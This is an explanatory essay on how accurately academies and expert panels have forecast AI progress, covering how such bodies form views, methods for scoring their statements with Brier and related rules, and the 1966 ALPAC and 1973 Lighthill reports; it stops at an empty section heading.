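# How well senior scientific bodies forecast AI progress, and how to choose advisers who forecast it well

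## The bodies compared and how each forms its view

Governments often ask scientists what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in a few years, and the answer depends a good deal on whom they ask. In November 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, three linked societies that advise the American government, released a study of AI and work that Congress had requested. Its co-chairs, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, said that they expected technical progress to continue, that they had laid out several scenarios, and that human choices would decide which one came about (Smith 2024, *AI and the Future of Work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell*). Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at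 almost all things".

An official planning a retraining programme could have read both that winter. Ten people with distinguished careers wrote the first, outside experts reviewed it, and the sponsor had no say in the wording. The second came from someone who had seen systems that no outsider had seen, and whose company makes its money selling them. The official has to decide how much weight to give each, and there is no obvious way to average a set of scenarios and a date. Past accuracy should settle part of the question, but before comparing records it helps to know who these people are and how they form their views.

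### Five groups of forecasters

A senior body is an academy, honorary fellowship or commissioned panel that picks its members mainly for past distinction. An academy's current members elect new ones. The National Academy of Sciences elects people for outstanding contributions to research, and the National Academy of Engineering elects them for extraordinary contributions to engineering. Honorary fellowships reward a career or service to the field and usually carry no duties. A commissioned panel is appointed to answer a particular question, and many of its members may not belong to an academy. On the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), four of the ten members belonged to an academy and seven were economists.

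The largest recent panel of this kind is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. The selectors looked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, then for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, with at most two members of any nationality. The published criteria did not include a record of accurate predictions, and neither do the grounds for election to the US academies. Members may still forecast well, since a fine researcher may also be a fine forecaster, but they were not chosen for that ability.

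Ordinary published AI researchers form a much larger and younger group. Anyone who publishes a paper in one of the main conferences or journals belongs to it, including doctoral students. These researchers issue no joint view, and their opinions reach governments through surveys, such as those by AI Impacts, a research group that asks recent conference authors when they expect machines to reach certain milestones. Respondents answer alone, often in a few minutes, and don't have to defend their answers to colleagues. The surveyors then report the median and the spread.

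Frontier practitioners build the most capable AI systems or evaluate them directly. They enter this group by being hired, or by running an outside testing group to which the companies give access. They publish their views in test results, in the safety documents that accompany new models, and in essays and interviews, mostly by executives. The main reason to listen to them is that they know things others do not. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. The case against listening to them is that they own shares, recruit staff and raise money in a market that rewards bold forecasts.

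Superforecasters qualify by their forecasting scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to roughly the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011. Most of the questions concerned geopolitics. Superforecasters estimate the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, and revise it as news arrives. Few have a background in machine learning, so on AI they read and judge what the other groups publish, which is a different skill from knowing the subject.

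The last group does not select its forecasters. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can open an account and enter a probability. On markets such as Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Once they join, accurate forecasters gain points or money. The forecast is a number that can change within an hour. The weakness of this method is that some questions get too little attention or effort. A question about an obscure benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring AI systems) may draw only a few dozen people, and a question that closes in 2050 gives them little reason to get it right.

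### How an academy makes a consensus report

Of the five, senior bodies have by far the most elaborate procedure, and the National Academies have documented theirs in detail. Others, such as the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA), follow much the same order, from a submitted question to an expert panel, then drafting, peer review and release.

The process begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency or Congress. Staff and board members work with the sponsor to write a "statement of task", which sets the study's questions, duration and cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering (NAE), the executive committee of a governing board must then approve the statement, often changes the task, and sometimes turns a study down. The statement determines what expertise the committee needs, and reviewers later check that the committee has kept within it. A committee asked to describe AI's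 effect on employment therefore has little room to publish a forecast of when machines will do original research, whatever its members think in private.

Once funding is secured, staff collect nominations from many sources, including the sponsor. The president of the National Academy of Sciences has the final say on every name, according to *Program Sponsors*, a National Academies page archived in 2016. Members volunteer their time, serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers, and are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. They hear evidence at public meetings, take written submissions and read the literature.

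The committee then deliberates in private and keeps its drafts confidential to prevent outside influence. This protects members from lobbying and from having to posture. But outsiders cannot tell whether a mild sentence reflects genuine agreement or a compromise between two people who disagreed sharply, which makes it less useful as a forecast.

The draft then goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not learn until publication. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, these reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must answer every comment but need not accept any of them. Independent monitors decide whether the answers are good enough. After sign-off, the sponsor receives the finished text and cannot ask for changes.

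These safeguards keep out unsupported claims, as intended, but they also hamper forecasting. In *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the National Academies undertake not to accept work for which the evidence base is insufficient, and their reviewers ask whether the evidence supports each statement. Hardly any claim about AI five years from now can meet that standard, so a committee that follows these rules will tend to describe the present carefully and the future in scenarios. Defenders of the practice can fairly answer that a wrong forecast under an academy's name does more harm than silence, but an official who has to act reads silence as a forecast of no great change. The UN panel called this problem an "evidence dilemma", because by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

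The National Academies say their studies typically take six to 18 months, with urgent ones shorter and complex ones longer, and the Washington State Academy of Sciences gives the same range for its projects. The future-of-work study took longer. Congress asked for it in the defence act for 2021, and work began in 2022. The committee met in person in March 2023 and nine more times online, and the report came out about 20 months after that first meeting. ChatGPT appeared while the study was under way. Mitchell told Smith that at the outset he had expected physical robots to be among the AI technologies with the greatest effect on jobs, and that language models sent the committee "back to square one". A faster committee might well have published a report that emphasised robots.

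Still, 18 months is a long time in this field. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow to between six and 23 times its starting value in 18 months. The National Academies allow changes while a report is in draft, but after that they make only minor corrections soon after release. If the science moves on, they may start a new study, but they do not revise the report.

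The National Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges* initiative aims to deliver advice within weeks or a few months. One of its first products on AI was *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), a June 2026 consultation. This faster format does not produce the consensus of an academy committee. Three named authors are responsible for the content, and the task statement in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* rules out formal findings, conclusions and recommendations. An official who quotes the consultation is therefore quoting three well-qualified people.

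The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report labelled "preliminary" on 1 July, with a comprehensive report to follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Its 40 members affirmed broad agreement but did not have to endorse every point. A senior body can therefore report within four months if it accepts a looser consensus, which suggests that academies are slow more because of their procedures than their members.

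### Where the groups overlap

The labels describe ways of forming a forecast, and one person can use several. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He also founded the AI institute Mila and helps run the research organisation LawZero. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and runs Google DeepMind, a frontier AI company. Both are eminent enough to belong in an academy, and Hassabis is also a frontier practitioner.

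Company staff also sit on panels. The National Academies' study of work had ten authors, including people from Microsoft, J.P. Morgan's AI research group and the payroll company ADP. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but one of the nine outside reviewers was Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. The two documents on the official's desk were therefore less separate than they looked, although reviewers do not endorse the final text or see it before release.

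This makes it risky to treat "the scientists" and "the companies" as opposing camps. The practical rule is to classify a forecast by how it was produced. Hassabis speaks as a practitioner in an interview, but a committee report he signs has gone through the committee's procedure and counts as the senior body's forecast. This overlap also leaves open whether a difference in accuracy comes from the people or from the procedure. If it comes from the procedure, replacing the eminent members would achieve little.

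### Capability and impact

Many disputes between these groups arise because some are discussing capability and others impact. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, and impact is its effect on the economy or society. In its United Nations report, the panel described the steps from one to the other: a technology exists, people gain access to it, firms adopt it by changing how they work, it spreads unevenly, and only then do economic outcomes change. Every step can be delayed. Firms need data, skills and money, they worry about risk, and their staff may resist.

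Jobs show why the distinction matters. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95% by 2026. Those scores measure capability and are the same in every country. The panel then reported that employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. That is plausible, but the American figure covers one narrow age group, so some of the gap may come from who was counted.

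Suppose a committee wrote in 2023 that AI would barely affect employment before 2026, and an engineer said that models would soon answer hard science questions better than most specialists. Both would have been right in Denmark. The forecasts don't conflict, because one is about employment and the other is about what models can do. But if the committee expected little effect on jobs because it thought the models would stay weak, the Danish figures would make it look right even though its reasoning was wrong, and its next forecast based on that reasoning is likely to fail. An official needs to know whether a forecast is about employment or about what models can do before giving anyone credit or blame for it.

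### The question to settle

Criticism of experts' AI forecasts is usually vague. The UN panel itself remarked that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". It did not say which experts, when they were asked, or how many years out they were. Without those details, the remark cannot help anyone choose an adviser.

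The question is whether senior bodies misjudged AI capability, in which direction, by how much, and compared with whom. A panel that always underestimates the pace of progress needs a different correction from one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates it. The size of an error can be measured, for example, in years early or late, or by a score for stated probabilities. Senior bodies should be compared with the other four groups on the same question, and with a baseline, a simple rule such as "the present trend continues" that takes almost no effort to apply. A body that forecasts less accurately than superforecasters but beats the baseline is still worth consulting.

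A committee's report reflects what its members knew at the last draft, perhaps months before release, while a platform's number on release day reflects information up to that morning. To judge the members' skill, one should compare their report with the platform's number from when they stopped writing. The official with the retraining programme should instead use the platform's number from the day the report arrived, because the official is choosing between the two sources as they stand that day.

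## Turning a report's statements into forecasts that can be scored

To compare a committee's report with a forecasting platform's number, a scorer first has to get numbers out of the report, and a report written in scenarios contains few. Suppose a panel had written in 2023, "In the near future, language models are unlikely to answer hard science questions as reliably as specialists." Nobody can mark that sentence right or wrong without deciding what "near future", "unlikely", "hard" and "reliably" mean, and anyone who decides after seeing the result can reach whichever verdict they like. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem with their own reports, and much of the method below comes from researchers who studied those reports.

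### From a sentence to a probability

The scorer first picks a document, before checking how its forecasts turned out, and collects every forward-looking sentence in it, including the dull ones. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, did this for 14 documents on international politics and found 237 events. Compound sentences have to be split. One of their documents, a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, played down the role of outside countries in both the violence and the prospects for stability. The researchers treated this as two events, and their raters later judged the first forecast wrong and the second right. Repeated forecasts count once, a rule that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied to six years of reports from a Canadian government unit.

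Next the scorer names the capability and the date. "Hard science questions" might become GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions, and "the near future" might become the end of 2026. Lehner and colleagues set a period where a document gave none, which is acceptable if the scorer interprets "near future" the same way for every panel. The scorer lists statements about jobs or growth separately from statements about what models can do.

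Readers interpret words of likelihood very differently. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. To prevent this, two governments have published scales that match such words to probabilities. The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The UK scale is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

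| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

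Neither government wrote its scale for academies, so a panel's "unlikely" may not have meant 20–45% to the people who signed it. If the panel published its own scale, the scorer should use it. Otherwise the scorer can use the midpoint of the range, then repeat the scoring at both ends. If the order of two panels depends on which end is used, the scorer can't rank them on that record. Lehner and colleagues instead had several people infer a probability for each event from the text of each document alone, then averaged the answers. One reader is not enough, because one of theirs averaged 71% and another 62% on the same documents.

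Both governments also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. A scorer who converts "We have low confidence in this judgement" into a probability of 20% is adding a forecast that isn't in the report.

The fourth step is to write down what evidence would settle the claim before looking for it. For the invented sentence, that could be the best model's score against specialists' scores on GPQA Diamond, with a named tester and a closing date. Where no measurement exists, people have to judge. Lehner and colleagues gave their raters only the list of events, put into the past tense, so that no rater knew what the document had predicted. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Some organisers let one person's opinion settle a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that a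 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Such a rule gives a clear answer, but it measures Bostrom's opinion rather than whether artificial general intelligence exists.

A score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline gives every question the same forecast, the base rate, which is the share of similar events that happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a comparison of language models on prediction-market questions, uses it to test whether a model does better than a forecast that ignores what each question is about. For quantities that change over time, the scorer can add two more baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual entrants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either. In AI, "no change" is usually easier to beat. The trend depends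 on who draws it, as the wide range of doubling times for software tasks showed, so the scorer has to fix the curve in advance, using only data that the panel could have seen.

### Two scoring formulas

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

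The logarithmic score takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the first and about 0.69 on the second, whatever happens.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$ expects a penalty of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$. The absolute gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows that a forecaster judged on that gap does best by going to an extreme, so someone who believes 30% would do best to say 0%.

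The two proper rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 10%, the Brier penalty is 0.81, and after a forecast of 1% it is 0.98. The logarithmic penalty doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, and at 0% it is infinite. If "never" is read as 0%, a panel that wrongly wrote it would have an infinite total penalty however good its other forecasts were, so a scorer may want to read it as 1%, the bottom of the American scale. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The scorer should therefore choose the rule beforehand too, based on how much worse a confident error would be for the official who relied on it.

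### Ten questions

Suppose two panels each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI, and three of the ten events happen. One panel says 10% every time. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% every time. The other panel says 30% every time and scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, illustrated the score with the same proportions, three rainy days out of ten. He reported 0.42 instead of 0.21 because he counted the errors on both "rain" and "no rain", while the modern version counts only one of them.

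The panel that says 30% seems to have won, but the result turns on a single question:

| Events that happen, out of ten | Always 10% | Always 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If one fewer event had happened, the panels would have tied. Even if 30% were exactly the right probability for every question and the questions were independent, the better panel would win only about 62% of the time, tie 23% and lose 15%.

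Even 50 questions can be too few to identify the better of two forecasters reliably. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus staff member, compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probabilities, with one who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster got the better score about 24% of the time. Few reports on AI contain 50 forecasts that can be scored.

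The panel that always says 30% also shows what an average score can hide. Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts, which Mandel and Barnes write as

$$B = \text{variance} - \text{discrimination} + \text{calibration error}$$

Variance depends only on how often the events happened, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Discrimination is the credit for giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to the others, and both panels earn zero because each gave the same probability every time. The calibration error is 0.04 for one panel and zero for the other. So the winning panel only matched the base rate, which nobody knew until the end. To avoid this, Brier took the baseline from past records. If those had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.22, and the winning panel would get a little credit for saying 30%.

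### Dates and levels

Many forecasts about AI name a year. If the forecaster gives only one, the error is the number of years between it and the event. A forecaster who gives probabilities for several deadlines has told us more, and the scorer can treat each deadline as a yes-or-no question and add up the squared gaps. This is the ranked probability score, which the documentation page *The theory of proper scoring rules* of the scoringrules software defines for any set of ordered categories:

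$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{j}(F_j - y_j)^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the stated probability that the event happens by deadline $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if it has happened by then. Suppose that in 2022 a panel gave AI a 10% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2024, 40% by the end of 2026 and 70% by the end of 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The panel's score is 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.46. A rival that said 30%, 60% and 80% gets 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.29, which is better overall even though its forecast for the first deadline was less accurate.

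Counting only the claims settled so far makes sceptics with distant dates look bad and enthusiasts with distant dates look good. If one person predicted in 2020 that machines would do a task before 2040, and another predicted that they would not, the only event that can settle either claim before 2040 is machines doing the task, which would prove the enthusiast right and the sceptic wrong. Scoring only deadlines that have already passed, using the probability each person's words implied for them, avoids this bias.

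For a level, such as a benchmark score, the continuous version of the same rule works. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the Brier score for every possible threshold, added together:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the stated probability that the result will be $x$ or lower, $y$ is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 for thresholds at or above that result and 0 below it. When the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the miss. On GPQA Diamond, where the best models scored 36% in 2023, a panel that forecast 70% for 2026 would have missed the result of about 95% by 25 points. The "no change" baseline would have missed by 59. A panel that gave even odds to 60% and 80% would score 20, better than the 25 for the single guess of 70%, because its forecast allowed for error. If the result had been exactly 70%, the single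 guess would have scored a perfect 0 and the split forecast 5.

Differences in percentage points mislead when benchmark scores are close to 100%. If a report forecasts 99% and the model scores 95%, the forecast is off by only four points, but the model made five times as many errors as forecast. If the official cares about errors, the scorer should state the forecast as an error rate and score it that way.

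### How scoring goes wrong

Lists of failed predictions are popular but nearly worthless as evidence. If a perfectly calibrated panel calls 100 developments 10% likely and ten of them happen, its Brier score is 0.09, which is good. A critic could still publish those ten as a list of errors, each with a penalty of 0.81, and every entry would be accurate. A list of only the other 90 would be just as misleading. Readers can recognise such a list when every item points the same way and the compiler cannot say how many sentences they read to find them.

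Hindsight can also affect how people read forecasts. Lehner and colleagues expected forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not. To check their own readers for a similar bias, they compared 11 documents read after the events with three read beforehand. Calibration was about the same, and the forecasts read beforehand separated events from non-events better, the opposite of what hindsight would produce. That is reassuring, but only three documents were read beforehand, and anybody rereading a 2021 report on language models now knows about ChatGPT. Using new reports would give a cleaner test, since readers can write down their probabilities in the week of publication.

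Some statements cannot be scored because no outcome would make them false. "AI could transform medicine", for example, will be true in 2040 whether or not AI has transformed medicine. The British guidance identifies "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as a pattern that implies a judgement without making it clear. As a quick test, the scoring team can try to describe a world in which the statement turned out false. If nobody on the team can, it is not a forecast. Another sign is that a rater who knows the subject well still answers "I don't know".

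More often the problem is the evidence. The invented sentence was about answering questions "as reliably as specialists", but GPQA Diamond is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A specialist also has to notice when a question is badly posed, and a model could score 95% without being able to do that. The benchmark alone is not enough to mark the panel wrong, or to mark an enthusiast right for having predicted "doctoral-level scientists in software". When a claim is right by one sensible measure and wrong by another, the scorer can score the narrower claim and label it as such, or leave the sentence open.

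Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the olympiad gold medal. General progress in large language models drove most of these results, so anyone who misjudged its pace was likely to miss all four. Roughly, $n$ questions with an average correlation of $\rho$ carry as much information as $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions count as 1.6, and ten count as 1.8. A run of misses in the same direction within one field is a sign of this problem. Adding questions from other fields helps. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their misses on AI.

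The last mistake is to assign a probability to a capability the report doesn't mention. An official may have to guess why the report leaves it out, but a scorer should not. The committee may have thought the matter obvious, impossible, or outside its statement of task, or may never have discussed it, and each of these reasons implies a different probability. The mistake is easy to spot because the scorer can't quote a sentence from the report to support the number. The one exception is a panel whose task was to name the main developments of the coming decade. If it missed one, that is a failure, and the scorer should record it separately as a gap in coverage.

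### Why most sentences stay unscored

Even reports written to predict yield fewer scorable forecasts than one would expect. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements by Canadian intelligence analysts. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 plain forecasts. In 372 of these, the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which they considered too vague to carry a number. For another 381, the coders could not clearly tell whether the predicted event had happened. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained, or 39% of the original judgements. These analysts were trying to be specific and attached numbers to their forecasts in internal copies. An academy committee's statement of task may not ask for predictions at all, so a smaller share of its statements will probably be scorable.

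When a scorer drops so many statements, readers may suspect that the inconvenient ones were dropped on purpose. Mandel and Barnes checked for this by putting the excluded forecasts back. The Brier score was 0.074 for the clear cases, 0.090 when they gave ambiguous outcomes partial credit, and 0.097 when they counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, so the good result did not come from the exclusions. Anyone who scores an AI panel can run the same check and publish the unscored sentences with the reason for leaving out each one.

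Even the statements that can be scored are a biased sample. Lehner and colleagues found that writers of short reports leave out the easy calls and write mostly about things they think will probably happen. A perfectly calibrated panel that published only its 75% forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.19, while a platform with many easy questions could score far better with no more skill. This selection affects calibration less, so calibration is the better measure of a report on its own. To compare a panel with superforecasters or a platform, the scorer needs the probabilities that the superforecasters or platform gave to the panel's own claims when the panel stopped writing. Alternatively, the scorer can ask everyone the same new questions, as organisers do when they test experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will.

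## What senior panels predicted about AI from 1966 to 2017

Nobody asked a rival group to forecast alongside the early panels, so the panels' predictions can only be scored against what happened afterwards and against simple baselines. The oldest report is one of the easiest to score because it defines success.

### Machine translation in 1966

In October 1963 the director of the US National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation. The foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on it for about a decade, mainly to translate Russian documents. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee first met in April 1964 and published its report, *Language and Machines*, in late 1966.

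The six people who wrote the 1966 ALPAC report knew the subject. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, lists the members other than Pierce as a psychologist, a linguist, an AI researcher and two people who had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

ALPAC counted a translation as machine translation only if a computer turned the original into useful text without any human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had managed it for general scientific writing, and ALPAC saw no prospect of it soon. The committee thought a sudden success was possible but "very unlikely".

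The evidence for this was decent. In one study, readers of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension with raw machine output than with a human translation, and they read 21% more slowly. Human editing of the machine's text cut the comprehension gap to 13%. In the earth sciences it hardly helped, and the gap went from 25% to 23%. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 words, while a government service that used human translators charged $16 for better work. (The first price counts Russian words and the second English ones, which narrows the difference a little.)

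ALPAC unfairly compared recent samples from four systems with sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, and pointed out that the 1954 sentences read better. As Hutchins objects, the 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, whereas the later systems were given ordinary text, and two of the four were still prototypes.

ALPAC's worst mistake was underestimating demand for translation. The government's translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month, so the committee saw no need for machines. When it learned that requests for one free translation programme were five times what the programme could handle, it dismissed the figure, saying that people will take any amount of almost anything free. People did use translation in very large amounts once it became free. The committee had looked only at American officials and scientists, and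 Hutchins faults it for overlooking commerce and industry.

Pierce was ahead of his time on method. In a letter printed at the front of the report, he warned that small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive". He thought researchers would meet the real problems only by working with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. He wanted $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres to do this research. Modern translation systems learn from enormous collections of text, although they don't use the hand-written grammars he had in mind.

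### Lighthill's twenty-five years

In 1972, Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an opinion from outside the field. He chose Sir James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. The AI pioneer John McCarthy describes him in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* as a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. *Lighthill Report* (1973) gives a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and of talking or writing to about 50 people.

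Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading print or translating. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", lay between them and included hand-eye machines and programs that played games or discussed toy blocks. He thought A and C had earned modest respect but B had failed.

His explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has $n$ choices at each of $r$ steps, it faces $n^r$ possible paths, so 30 choices over ten steps give about 590 trillion. No likely increase in computer speed would keep up with that growth. Programs avoided the explosion only when people wrote in detailed knowledge of the subject, as chess programmers did by specifying what a good position looked like. Even then, the best programs of 1972 played at the level of strong club players in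 England.

Lighthill reported, and clearly shared, the view that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic to expect in the 20th century. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years, with automation joining engineering, brain modelling joining psychology and biology, and the work between them dwindling. He added that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", that speech recognition techniques for learning from many speakers looked feasible only for a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits, and that the outlook for commercially valuable machine translation was bad.

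The council published a reply by Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex. He argued that category B was the field's basic research, with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He also pointed out that broken promises are weak evidence of the value of what researchers have achieved. He accepted that the combinatorial explosion made blind search hopeless and that nobody yet knew how to make a program devise its own shortcuts. But he thought it impossible to know how far or how quickly researchers would get by using large bodies of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's pessimism close to an act of faith.

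Lighthill was closer to the truth for the rest of the century. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the field's acceleration to the late 1990s, when researchers turned to sub-problems and practical applications, much as he had advised. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using fast search and hand-built rules for judging positions, a much more powerful version of the chess programs he had described. Sutherland's caution looks better after 2000. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself and finding its own shortcuts. This doesn't contradict Lighthill's forecast, because he declined to speculate beyond the end of the century.

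### Right for a decade or more, and the price

Four statements in the ALPAC and Lighthill reports are clear enough to score. On the US intelligence scale, ALPAC's "very unlikely" has a midpoint of 12.5%, and Lighthill's flat dismissals fit the lowest band, which has a midpoint of 3%. ALPAC gave no deadline for a quick success, so the ten years used here is a guess. Lighthill's undated remarks are scored over 25 years, the period his own outlook covered.

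| Forecast event | Probability | Deadline | Happened? | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC: useful translation of general scientific text without human editing | 12.5% | 1976 | No | 0.02 |
| Lighthill: general learning systems with a large body of knowledge | 3% | 2000 | No | under 0.01 |
| Lighthill: recognition of handwritten characters | 3% | 1997 | Yes | 0.94 |
| Lighthill: speech recognition that learns from many speakers, beyond a tiny vocabulary | 3% | 1997 | Yes | 0.94 |

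By 1997 banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. The first two forecasts have an excellent average score of 0.01, but all four average 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. How good the record looks therefore depends on whether saying that something "appears" out of reach counts as a forecast. The remark was correct as a description of the methods of 1972, and a strict scorer would leave it out. But the council was deciding which research to fund next, and a funder will read "completely out of reach" as a prediction.

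The "no change" baseline, which gives every advance a probability of zero, scores 0 on the first two and 0.50 on all four, almost the same as the panels. The panels did well where little changed and badly where something did, so the record shows that they judged existing methods soundly but gives no sign that they could predict which obstacles would be overcome.

The panels' defenders can say that "no change" was a good forecast in 1966, and that hardly any eminent AI researchers were making it. Several of the field's founders had promised much faster progress. Lighthill quoted letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people were possible by 2000. Fifty years after ALPAC's report, the National Science and Technology Council reported that machine translation had become usable only in the previous several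 years. A minister who had believed the enthusiasts would have wasted a lot of money.

Both reports affected the research they judged. According to Hutchins, ALPAC ended substantial American funding of the field for some 20 years and left the public believing that machine translation was hopeless. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, found only a small number of US institutions with projects still running. ALPAC doesn't deserve all the blame, since work at Harvard and at the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped before it reported, and the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee also hadn't wanted such a wide retreat. The Academy asked Pierce for his letter on computational linguistics partly because it feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding that too.

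The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among academics in Britain and at the council. That loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in September 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey computing programme. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations and had favoured continued work on automation and brain modelling.

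When a forecast of slow progress leads to budget cuts, the cuts help make it come true, which weakens the claim that events proved these panels right. ALPAC's forecast can be partly checked against Europe and Japan, where work continued but did not produce general translation without editing in the next decade either. However, those programmes lost whatever the Americans would have contributed. ALPAC probably did more lasting harm by calling useful machine translation neither immediate nor predictable without setting a date to reassess it, so its readers went on quoting a judgement about the computers of 1965.

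### Reassurance without dates

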